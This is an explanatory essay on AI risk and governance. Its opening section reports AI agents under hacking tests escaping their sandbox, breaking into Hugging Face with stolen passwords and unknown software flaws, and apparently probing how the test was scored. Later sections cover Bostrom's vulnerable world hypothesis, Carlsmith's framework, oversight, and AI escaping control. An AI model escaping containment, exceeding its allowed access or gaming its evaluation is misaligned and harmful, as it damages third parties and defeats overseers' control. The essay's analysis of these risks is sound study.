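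In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, they used stolen passwords and previously unknown software flaws, but reached only limited internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face cancelled the credentials and repaired the flaws. In August, the independent evaluator METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The incident seems to support defences outside the model, but the damage may have been small partly because the agents weren't trying to do more.

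Commentators classify the failure differently. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* treats it as a textbook case of misalignment, in which an AI pursues success at its task in ways its makers didn't intend. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, places it in Charles Perrow's category in the title of its commentary, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). The two descriptions are compatible, since the first is about the agents' goals and the second is about the system in which OpenAI was testing them. But it is doubtful that the case meets Perrow's condition that everyone tried very hard to be safe. California alleges in a lawsuit filed in November that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate.

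### Danger during development

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deployment, not development. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, had already criticised policies that overlook the difficulty of creating powerful AI safely. The attack on Hugging Face supports this concern, because it came from a test rather than a product in use by customers. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that such testing was normal and had gone on for years, but that the models had become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

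Even when a model does harm before anyone has put it to use, the danger depends partly on the setting in which it is tested. The agents needed a route from their isolated environment to the internet, and enough time before somebody stopped them. On a computer with no connection to anything else, the same agents could not have reached Hugging Face. MIRI accepts that such isolation could keep even a superintelligence harmless, but says that nobody would build one just to keep it isolated. In Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, the engineer Daniel Alabi faults OpenAI for assessing the model's intent only at the start, with little context. He thinks testers should reassess a long task whenever the AI gains a new ability.

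Theft is a danger even before a model is released, because someone who copies the model's weights from the developer's computers avoids every safeguard planned for customers. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as McDermid and colleagues describe it, therefore includes security measures against theft as well as controls on deployment.

These cases are a reason for regulators not to wait until a company releases a model. But the danger still depends on the setting, including the quality of the isolation and the locks.

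### How the answer differs between misuse, accident and misalignment

One can test each case by keeping the model fixed and changing everything else. In cases of misuse, these changes can create or eliminate the harm. For example, a thief can do harm with the same paragraph that a charity sends harmlessly. For misuse, then, Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly right that safety is not a property of the model. The exceptions are output that is harmful in itself and abilities so dangerous that withholding them justifies refusing some honest users.

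The model contributes more to accidents. A program that misses one tumour in ten will miss about as many in any hospital with similar patients, so its error rate can be close to a property of the model. The accident rate also depends on the hospital, because whether a patient dies may depend on whether a doctor checks the result. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it makes sense to study models for errors of this kind, and mention an investigation in which most models often gave wrong answers to questions about elections.

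Every copy of a misaligned model has the same goals, so the causal basis of the danger is in the model. Whether those goals lead to harm depends on what the model can reach and who can stop it. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, nobody could stop such a model in any setting where it was useful, and its safety would depend on the model alone. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, whether a model causes harm will continue to depend on how good the defences are. The answer depends on how the model's abilities compare with those of the people and machines defending against it, so it can't be found by examining the model alone.

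## Dangerous technologies and civilisational competence

Two philosophers have weighed the dangers of new technologies against civilisation's capacity to manage them. Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, asked whether some future invention would devastate any world governed as loosely as ours. Joe Carlsmith, writing about advanced AI, separates how hard the technology is to make safe from how well civilisation copes with that difficulty.

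### Easy nukes

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do moderate harm or mix good with bad. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody has drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People couldn't put a black ball back after drawing it, because they can't un-invent things.

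Bostrom's main example comes from nuclear history. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These materials are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks us to suppose instead that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

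Bostrom imagines that people could have made nuclear bombs using sheet glass and electricity. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, some students would have guessed the reason. The police could have confiscated panes of glass, but broken pieces would have remained for years. After people had destroyed a few cities, Bostrom expects paid informants, frequent raids on homes and executions on the spot. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb, and the danger returns when the survivors relearn how to make sheet glass and generate electricity.

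### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, informally, that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's exact version, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". By this condition he means a world order with three features:

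- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly disapprove of the act.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. Countries have no dependable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate, especially when their security is at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

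Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. That is more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic changes in policing and government, and a disaster could do that without killing everyone.

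The word "sufficiently" is a weak point. If it means "by enough to prevent the devastation", the last clause can't be false. The hypothesis is then that a world that keeps all three features will eventually acquire something that devastates it. Bostrom doesn't try to prove the hypothesis. He regards it as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

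He describes four types of vulnerability, which he numbers a little oddly:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong reasons to do something hugely destructive | Whoever launches nuclear weapons first escapes retaliation |
| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | Greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C |
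| 0 | People use a technology in good faith, and a hidden risk destroys them | A physics experiment converts the Earth into strange matter |

A technology that is harder to use can still create a Type 1 vulnerability if each use is more destructive. If five people with some training needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if they could instead spend the year making a disease that would kill billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

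He mentions AI as a possible case of Type 2a. In a race to build superintelligence, the leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it was safe and losing the lead to a more reckless competitor.

### How the colour of a ball depends on society

Under Bostrom's exact statement, a ball's colour depends partly on the society that draws it, although the urn metaphor suggests that the colour is fixed beforehand. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000. Suppose each of them has a bomb that would kill a million people. Devastation, at 1.2 billion deaths, would then take 1,200 successful attacks. If the police stopped 99% of the attackers, the remaining 80 would kill 80 million people, which is horrific but, on deaths alone, well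 short of devastation. Whether the bomb is a black ball therefore depends on how many attackers the police stop, even though its physics stays the same.

Policing that is good enough for one weapon may be far too weak for another. If each of the 8,000 had a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, and the police independently had a 99.99% chance of stopping each of them, there would still be a 55% chance that at least one released it.

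Governments' attitudes matter as well. According to Bostrom, a technology that gave an advantage to whoever struck first would be much less alarming if the countries that had it got on as well as Finland and Sweden do. A vulnerability can also disappear if someone invents an affordable defence.

Being a black ball is therefore an extrinsic property, like a key's power to open a particular door, although its causal basis is in the physics. Bostrom specifies which harm he means, and he applies his strong claim to every world with the three features but not to worlds that have lost them. He says that highly effective policing and global governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities, so people could safely go on inventing.

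Type 0 fits this account less well. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. In 1954 their successors predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. If the earlier calculation had been wrong instead, everyone would have died. Bostrom counts a case as Type 0 only if the people in charge would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination. In such a case, neither better policing nor a world government would have prevented the disaster, though better physics might have. Such a technology would be dangerous in nearly any society that didn't know about the risk.

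Bostrom also uses "technology" broadly, to include ideologies and ways of organising institutions. A new form of government could therefore be a black ball, which makes it harder to separate the technology from the society.

### Fragility without a black ball

Critics often complain that Bostrom still treats technology as the main source of danger. In his examples, the danger begins with an invention, and society's weaknesses matter because of what that invention can do.

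Even if every ball is white or grey, civilisation might collapse under the accumulated weight of them. David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) adds this possibility to Bostrom's four types. A farm once depended on a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could borrow from its neighbours if it lost one of them. A modern farm may depend on satellites, chip factories and remote servers, and many farms depend on the same ones. If a system needs all of its N components, and component *i* fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the chance that the system fails is

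1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N)

Suppose a system fails if any of its components fails, and each component has an independent 1% chance of failing in a year. A system with ten components then has about a 10% chance of failing that year, and one with a hundred has a 63% chance. Giving each of the hundred components an independent backup of the same quality would cut that to about 1%, but the backups help much less if they share a supplier. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers discovered that their various suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which the disaster had shut down. Manheim cites research on several industries in which 12% to 13% of firms' direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further up the supply chain.

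He argues that companies will do too little about this. A firm that fails loses at most its own business, although its failure may bring down others, so it has no financial reason to pay for all the resilience that society needs. Modest precautions may even make matters worse. If they prevent the small failures that would have exposed a weakness, people will keep building on it, and the eventual failure will be larger.

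Manheim's argument requires that technologies in at least one critical field keep gaining efficiency at the expense of resilience, that resources not become so abundant that everyone can afford spares, and that at least some weaknesses remain hard to find. He admits that computer networks seem to be a counterexample, because engineers have made them very robust, but replies that engineers prepare only for the faults they expect. His evidence supports the claim that hidden dependence is common, but gives much less support to his stronger hypothesis that the chance of a shock big enough to cause complete collapse will approach certainty if development continues indefinitely.

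Bostrom could reply that his exact statement already covers this, since he writes of "a set of capabilities" rather than one invention. Manheim agrees that the two hypotheses are compatible, and compares firms' neglect of resilience to the climate example. Fragility could then count as a kind of Type 2b, in which many firms each save a little money by cutting reserves. The remedies still differ. Manheim thinks global governance could help, but that catching would-be attackers would do nothing for a world close to accidental collapse. He wants more funding for technologies that make systems resilient.

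A year before Bostrom's paper, *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) made the broader criticism that existential risk researchers paid too much attention to sudden events that could kill everyone directly. It applied the disaster researchers' formula to existential risks to include vulnerability and exposure. Past civilisations often declined slowly, and a small shock could destroy a society that was already weak.

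Vulnerabilities differ in how people come to have them. Some are part of being human, such as the need for a constant supply of food. Others come from omission, such as the lack of shelters for a global catastrophe, or from negligence, such as growing the same few staple crops everywhere. Governments also keep some deliberately. An intelligence service may leave a flaw in widely used software so that it can attack rivals later. A nuclear power may keep missiles ready to launch on a warning that could be false, because it believes this readiness deters its enemies.

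Liu and colleagues accept that some hazards are so extreme that vulnerability hardly matters. Their example, a physics experiment that makes the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable, is much like Bostrom's Type 0 example. For the other types, they and Bostrom disagree mostly about where to start the analysis. Bostrom himself says the root cause of our exposure is weak policing and weak global governance, which are facts about society.

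The critics are right, however, that Bostrom holds society fixed and varies the technology. A change in society alone might also make the world vulnerable, for example if the nuclear powers kept their current weapons but came to hate each other much more. Bostrom's definitions allow for this, but his urn metaphor draws attention away from it.

### Who would run the surveillance

For a technology as easy to use as the glass-and-battery bomb, Bostrom considers a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software would watch the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

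Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. They also reject the defence that it is only a thought experiment, because Bostrom published it in a policy journal and promoted it in a TED talk. They think experts should not assume that the public would accept the risk of an authoritarian takeover in exchange for protection from the danger the system is meant to prevent.

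Bostrom agrees that surveillance could help despots put down rebellions, and he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone could use the system. He says he offers no judgment on whether the benefits would outweigh such harms, but he thinks his argument should make people more favourable to surveillance. He also discusses building the system in advance, because a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. Cremer and Kemp are therefore right to treat his discussion of surveillance as more than idle speculation, although they go too far in saying he argues that it is needed.

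They also object to separating direct existential risks from the "risk factors" that merely make them worse. They doubt that anyone can say which catastrophes would permanently change humanity's course, since economists struggle to forecast national output a year ahead. Bostrom avoids part of this difficulty by counting deaths and lost output, which doesn't require a view about humanity's long-term potential. But he still has to judge when devastation would be "extremely likely", which requires forecasting how a whole society would behave.

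In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that Bostrom relies too much on the idea that invention is random. A good car mechanic has a clear mental map of which parts of a car do what, without knowing every part. Ćirković wants researchers to map possible technologies similarly, to find the black balls before anyone draws them from the urn. Bostrom allows for some foresight when he imagines balls whose textures hint at their colour. But a map detailed enough to locate a black ball might also help the wrong people find it, much as Szilard's warnings would have done.

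Ćirković also proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism, which he believes turns many people into enemies of humanity. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence, but if he is right, oppressive surveillance might create some of the attackers it is meant to catch.

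Reducing the apocalyptic residual might also achieve less than one would expect. Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk from Type 1 technologies by only about 5% or 10%, because we don't know how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. If a weapon let one person kill at least a million people, it might about as plausibly let that person kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the number required lies between half the present number and all of it. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two is about 0.3 of a factor of ten, so if our uncertainty covers four factors of ten, the chance that the required number falls in that range is about 0.3 ÷ 4, or 7.5%.

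### Carlsmith's two profiles

Bostrom asks whether there is a technology that would be dangerous for a world like ours. Carlsmith starts from a technology that people are already developing and asks how likely they are to cope with it.

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) defines failure as AI systems escaping human control and becoming the dominant actors on the planet. Victory means avoiding this while gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. In a third outcome, "costly non-failure", people stay safe but give up some of those benefits.

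The problem profile consists of the technical facts that determine how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. These include which kinds of training lead an AI to scheme against its developers, and how much performance a developer loses by keeping an AI's reasoning readable to people. The competence profile is the range of problem profiles on which civilisation would avoid failure, so a more competent civilisation would avoid failure on harder problems.

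Carlsmith explains in words how to combine the two. Taking the chance of each problem profile, one multiplies it by the chance of avoiding failure on that profile, and adds up the results. The chance of failure works in the same way:

P(failure) = Σ P(profile) × P(failure given profile and competence)

Suppose there are only two possible profiles, with these made-up numbers:

| Problem profile | Chance that we face it | Chance of failure at low competence | Chance of failure at high competence |
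|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Hard | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Overall | 1 | 0.48 | 0.212 |

The overall risk is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48 at low competence and 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.212 at high competence. If civilisation's competence is low now, the default risk is 0.48, while the all-things-considered risk also allows for the chance that competence will improve.

Greater competence removes nine-tenths of the danger on the easy profile and less than half on the hard one. Even so, more of the total improvement comes from the hard profile, 0.16 compared with 0.108, because it started with much more danger. Once competence is high, the hard profile accounts for 0.2 of the remaining 0.212, so work that helps only if the problem is easy could then reduce the total by at most 0.012.

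Two people can arrive at the same overall risk for different reasons. Someone who assumes high competence but thinks there is a 96% chance that the problem is hard will also get 0.48. The first person reached that figure with a moderate view of the technology and a low opinion of society's competence. Asking each of them only for the overall probability would not reveal this disagreement.

The example simplifies a good deal. Carlsmith defines a profile as either inside or outside civilisation's range, but his formula allows for luck, so a civilisation may survive a given problem half the time. Both profiles also have many dimensions, and he warns that a strategy such as studying the inside of models may work well on one profile and badly on another. Which problems are harder may therefore depend on the society. An alert civilisation could find a severe fault that shows up early in testing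 easier to handle than a milder one that stays hidden. Bostrom similarly thinks governments are much more likely to take the vulnerabilities he describes seriously after some spectacular warnings.

Carlsmith wants to raise competence where it will do the most good, which may be quite different from ensuring safety on every possible profile. He imagines a breakthrough that lets anyone turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence that could easily take over the world, a case much like the easy-nukes scenario. He worries that people who plan mainly for such a case will end up supporting highly coercive global government, with all its other dangers. Yet he finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and objects to strategies that seem to imply "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die".

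The two philosophers differ here mostly in emphasis. Bostrom asks what would protect civilisation against vulnerabilities in general, which leads him to extreme measures, though he too recommends starting with limited ones, such as closer oversight of biology laboratories. Carlsmith's formula gives a reason to weigh the extreme measures by how likely they are to be needed.

### The capability frontier and the safety range

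Carlsmith breaks competence down with a simple model of a single AI developer. The developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or released so far. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful AI that it could build and release safely. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range, and three "security factors" help it to do so:

- Safety progress extends the safety range. It includes better control of an AI's motives, but also limits on what the AI can reach and stronger defences in the outside world.
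- Risk evaluation tells the developer where the frontier and the edge of the range are, and where the next project is likely to put them.
- Capability restraint is the ability to stop or change course when going on would be unsafe. It can come from a company's own caution, from agreements between companies, or from law.

He compares the developer to an expedition in a dark cave where some walls are covered with slime that gives off poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly. Risk evaluation is a torch, which is currently weak. Capability restraint is the explorers' ability to stand still until they have cleared the way.

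Suppose we could score AI systems on a single scale. A developer's best system scores 60, and its safety range goes up to 70. If the best system's score rises by 10 points a year and the top of the safety range by 5, they meet at 80 after two years. From then on, the developer must slow to 5 points a year or speed up its safety progress. It also needs to know that the limit is 80. If its evaluators believe the limit is 90, the developer will go 10 points too far even if it sincerely intends to stop in time. Good evaluation without restraint doesn't help either, because the developer would know the limit and pass it anyway.

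A second developer might have a frontier of 65 and a safety range that ends at 50. The first developer's caution does not directly change this, and fear of falling behind may weaken that caution. Carlsmith therefore looks at what determines every developer's position, including published safety research, shared testing methods, and rules that bind them all.

He treats "backdrop capacity", or how well civilisation functions in general, as the background to the three security factors. It covers wealth, health and education, the quality of public discussion, trustworthy institutions, and virtues such as prudence. AI may itself strengthen or weaken it. In disaster research terms, the security factors are mostly preparedness, while backdrop capacity is closer to resilience.

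The safety range depends on defences in the outside world as well as on a developer's models. Carlsmith separates the facts people have to deal with from what they do about them. This differs slightly from the distinction between hazard and capacity, because competence in his sense also includes work that disaster researchers would count as reducing the hazard, such as giving an AI better motives.

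### Whether technical facts are "set by Nature"

Carlsmith says that the problem profile is "set by Nature" rather than under our control. This may seem wrong, since developers choose what kind of AI to build and how to train it. A company that rewards an AI only for results may get a different system from a company that also checks how the AI achieved them.

His own examples suggest an answer. Many of them are facts about what would happen if people did something, such as which training methods would lead to scheming. People choose the methods but not those facts. Similarly, chemistry determined what each way of making carbaryl would involve, but Union Carbide chose which one to use at Bhopal. If we understand the problem profile as a complete list of such conditional facts, the choice of what to do belongs to competence.

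The split still holds on this reading, but it becomes harder to say what a "hard" problem is. Suppose that, in a given society, general-purpose AI agents would have a 50% chance of escaping human control, and narrower tools a 5% chance. Both figures could be true under a single problem profile. If every company builds agents, part of the risk comes from that choice, but observers may conclude that AI is a hard problem. They may still be right if the narrower tools can't do what people want AI for.

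Carlsmith acknowledges the alternatives in an earlier essay in the same series, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*. He mentions AI systems that are not agents, agents with uneven abilities, and agents that care only about short-term results. People might use these to gain most of the benefits of superintelligence, though perhaps more slowly or at greater cost. If nobody builds superintelligent agents at all, he calls this "avoiding" the alignment problem. He therefore treats the kind of AI as something people can choose, and he counts steering development towards a safer kind as part of capability restraint.

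Other items on his list are harder to separate from society. He includes the "competitiveness hit" from keeping an AI's reasoning readable. The loss of speed or accuracy in a given system is a technical matter, but the harm to a company depends on whether its rivals accept the same loss. A law that applied to all of them could remove most of the disadvantage. The iPhone scenario also depends on attackers having a large advantage over defenders, which he treats as a technical parameter. Rebecca Slayton found that in cybersecurity this advantage depends heavily on how well organisations manage their software.

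Whether a factor counts as fixed also depends on who is making the decision. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that there are limits to what any particular "we" can control. A safety researcher at one company cannot change a competitor's choice of training method, and can reasonably treat it as fixed, like the laws of physics. A group of governments that could regulate all the companies could change that choice, so for them it is a matter of competence.

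## "Is AI an existential risk?" as a yes-or-no question

*Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) collects short answers from five researchers in Australia. It was published on 6 October 2025 by The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some comparably permanent disaster. Three of the researchers answered no and two answered yes, but their reasons don't divide along the same lines.

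| Expert | Answer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aaron Snoswell | No | The real risk is that people make poor choices about how to build and use AI |
| Niusha Shafiabady | Yes | As AI becomes more capable, large-scale misuse becomes likelier and human control weaker |
| Sarah Vivienne Bentley | No | People write, fund and regulate AI, so any threat is human |
| Seyedali Mirjalili | Yes | People could destroy civilisation by using AI for war and surveillance |
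| Simon Coghlan | No | Present AI is seriously limited, and there is little sign of superintelligence soon |

Only Coghlan's "no" rests mainly on what the technology can't do. Snoswell also calls today's systems brittle, but he adds that all AI risks ultimately stem from human choices. Bentley allows that "perhaps AI does pose an existential threat", but answers no because she thinks the threat comes from people. Mirjalili answers yes, though he too worries more about people using AI than about AI taking over by itself. Snoswell and Shafiabady give opposite answers, but both want safeguards. He calls for oversight and responsible development, and she calls for enforceable limits and independent testing.

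Coghlan's reason has held up least well. He wrote that language models can't reliably understand logic, though he accepted that a breakthrough might change this. A year later, Constantin reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

### Four readings

People can take the question in at least four ways:

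- Could an existential catastrophe from AI happen at all?
- Will it happen by default, if society responds only as it does now?
- How likely is it all things considered, after weighing every response society might make by how likely it is?
- Would it happen even if society made the best response it realistically could?

Hardly anyone denies that AI could cause a catastrophe. Even Coghlan doesn't rule out the technology that would make one possible. But few people think a catastrophe would happen despite the best response, because one possible response is not to build the dangerous system. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, still think a halt would prevent this. Someone who thinks even the best response would fail must believe that no realistic government could enforce a halt or make the technology safe.

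Most of the real disagreement is therefore about default risk and all-things-considered risk. Default risk is ambiguous, because "as it does now" could mean that governments keep exactly the laws they have today, or that they keep reacting to incidents as they have so far, which would bring some new laws. Forecasters who assume the second meaning will usually give a lower default risk, closer to their all-things-considered figure.

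### How two people can agree about AI and disagree about the answer

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on how likely a catastrophe would be after each of three responses, but not on which response to expect.

| What society does | Chance of catastrophe if it does this | How likely Ana thinks this is | How likely Ben thinks this is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as now | 30% | 70% | 10% |
| Regulates moderately | 5% | 20% | 40% |
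| Makes the best realistic response | 1% | 10% | 50% |

Ana's all-things-considered risk is 0.7 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 22%. Ben's is 0.1 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% + 0.5 × 1%, or 5.5%. (Carlsmith's formula is the same kind of sum, but over the technical facts instead of the responses.) If both call anything above 10% an existential risk, Ana will answer yes and Ben no. They agree on every conditional probability in the table and disagree only about what governments and companies will do.

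They would give the same answer to a more exact question, since both put the default risk at 30% and the risk under the best response at 1%.

They could also give different answers even if they agreed about the risks. If Ana adopted Ben's view of politics but thought the question was about default risk, she would still say yes, because 30% is above their threshold. Ben would still say no, because he is thinking of the all-things-considered risk.

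### Asteroid YR4 and nuclear war

Percentages can also express different kinds of uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by comparing an asteroid strike with nuclear war. In early 2025, astronomers estimated that the asteroid YR4 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. If nobody intervened, it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, so the true chance was 0 or 1. The 2% reflected imprecise measurements, and better ones settled the matter. By contrast, a 10% estimate of the risk of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects a future that could still go either way, so more observation probably won't settle it.

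"AI as Normal Technology" calls a risk speculative if we don't know whether the true risk is zero and research might settle the question. By this definition, the asteroid 2024 YR4 was a speculative risk and nuclear war is not. The paper describes catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative of the AI risks it discusses, because the argument for it rests on assumptions that researchers could test. The definition includes risks that aren't far-fetched, such as YR4, which astronomers had excellent reasons to take seriously.

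The two cases differ less than they seem to. If the laws of physics already determine everything that will happen, the true chance of a nuclear war is also 0 or 1. The practical question is whether anyone can learn the outcome in time to act.

Even the asteroid involves both kinds of uncertainty once we allow for a response. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) says that people can prevent an asteroid impact with vigilance and enough warning. Suppose governments had a 75% chance of deflecting YR4 if it turned out to be on course to hit Earth. The default risk would be 2%, and the all-things-considered risk would be a quarter of that, or 0.5%. Astronomers can estimate the default risk by measuring the orbit, but the 75% depends on how well governments would respond.

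Misalignment is also a mixture. Whether a particular training method would give a powerful AI dangerous goals is an unknown fact, like the asteroid's orbit. Whether companies will use that method, notice the problem and stop is still undecided, more like a war. Suppose there is a 50% chance that present methods produce such goals and, if they do, a 60% chance that people fail to prevent a catastrophe, so the overall risk is 30%. Conclusive research into the methods would move the overall risk to either zero or 60%. Better institutions would lower the 60% chance of failure even if nobody learned anything new about AI.

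Astronomers could measure the path of the asteroid YR4 without altering it, and it stayed the same while they worked. AI risk is different because developers keep changing their methods, so an answer for this year's models may not hold for next year's, and because some of the most informative experiments would require building a more dangerous system. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that research could reduce this uncertainty, but perhaps not before people have to decide.

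Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on AI risk. Insurers can count past car accidents, and poker players have an exact model of the deck, but forecasters of AI catastrophes have no comparable data or model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds the objection, familiar from Kaplan and Garrick's tables, that nobody can list every harmful event in advance. This matters less for a single estimate of extinction, because people can guess the chance that something will kill everyone without listing every possible cause, though they will have little evidence for the guess.

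### Four ways to survive

One way to make the guess more disciplined is to break it into parts. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), start from an argument with two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

If humanity survives, one of these premises must be false. The paper describes two ways each premise could fail and argues that each way faces its own difficulties.

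| Survival story | What saves humanity | Premise that fails | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science proves too hard | 1 | Progress has been fast, and companies are spending heavily on more |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | 1 | Developers are in a race that none of them can stop alone |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us | 2 | AI and people would compete for resources and control |
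| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | 2 | Small risks add up over thousands of years |

Whether AI progress plateaus depends almost entirely on technical facts. The plateau would have to be low to rule out existential risk, because AI might not need superintelligence to be dangerous. Millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities could be enough if people put them in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy.

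A cultural plateau depends on society. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the more plausible ways a ban could come about, much as the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships. But car accidents kill over a million people a year and have not led to a ban on cars.

Part of the case against alignment rests on companies' incentives rather than technical difficulty. Suppose a company built a powerful AI that had no interest in people and flew off into space. Humanity would be safe from that system, but the company would go back to work on one it could use. The demand for useful AI therefore works against one of the easier ways for AI to be harmless.

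Oversight needs both technology and people. Engineers would have to develop reliable lie detectors and off switches for AI, and somebody would have to watch the results and act on them. The difficulty of oversight also depends heavily on the time frame, which Cappelen and colleagues set at a few thousand years. If oversight left a 0.1% chance of destruction each year, the total risk would be 1% over a decade but 95% over three thousand years. Someone thinking about the next decade could reasonably call the same oversight a success.

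To estimate the overall risk, they treat the stories as four layers of protection and multiply the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They do this for several imaginary people. The last column below shows their figures recalculated on the assumption that nobody bans the research, which gives something closer to a default risk.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction | Chance if there is no ban |
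|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 27% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

The pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each layer differ only by a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is overconfident and that the chance of destruction is probably at least 5%. They point out that even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance needs to be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work to keep the chance of destruction below 5%.

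Their figures depend on how many layers one counts. A person who gives every layer an even chance gets 6.25% with four layers, 25% if they merge those into two, and 1.6% if they split them into six. A careful forecaster would change the odds on each layer to match, but someone who chose 50% because it sounded moderate probably wouldn't.

The layers can also interfere with one another, as when successful oversight prevents a ban on research. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a city. Because the city survives, nobody passes the ban that would have saved everyone, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity.

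### Forecasts and the responses they assume

The best-known single estimate comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 over the next century. He explains that his figures allow for people taking such risks more seriously in future, and that they would be substantially higher under business as usual. He puts the total existential risk from all causes at 1 in 6, and compares humanity's course to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects people to remove in time. The comparison implies a total risk of about 1 in 3 without that response.

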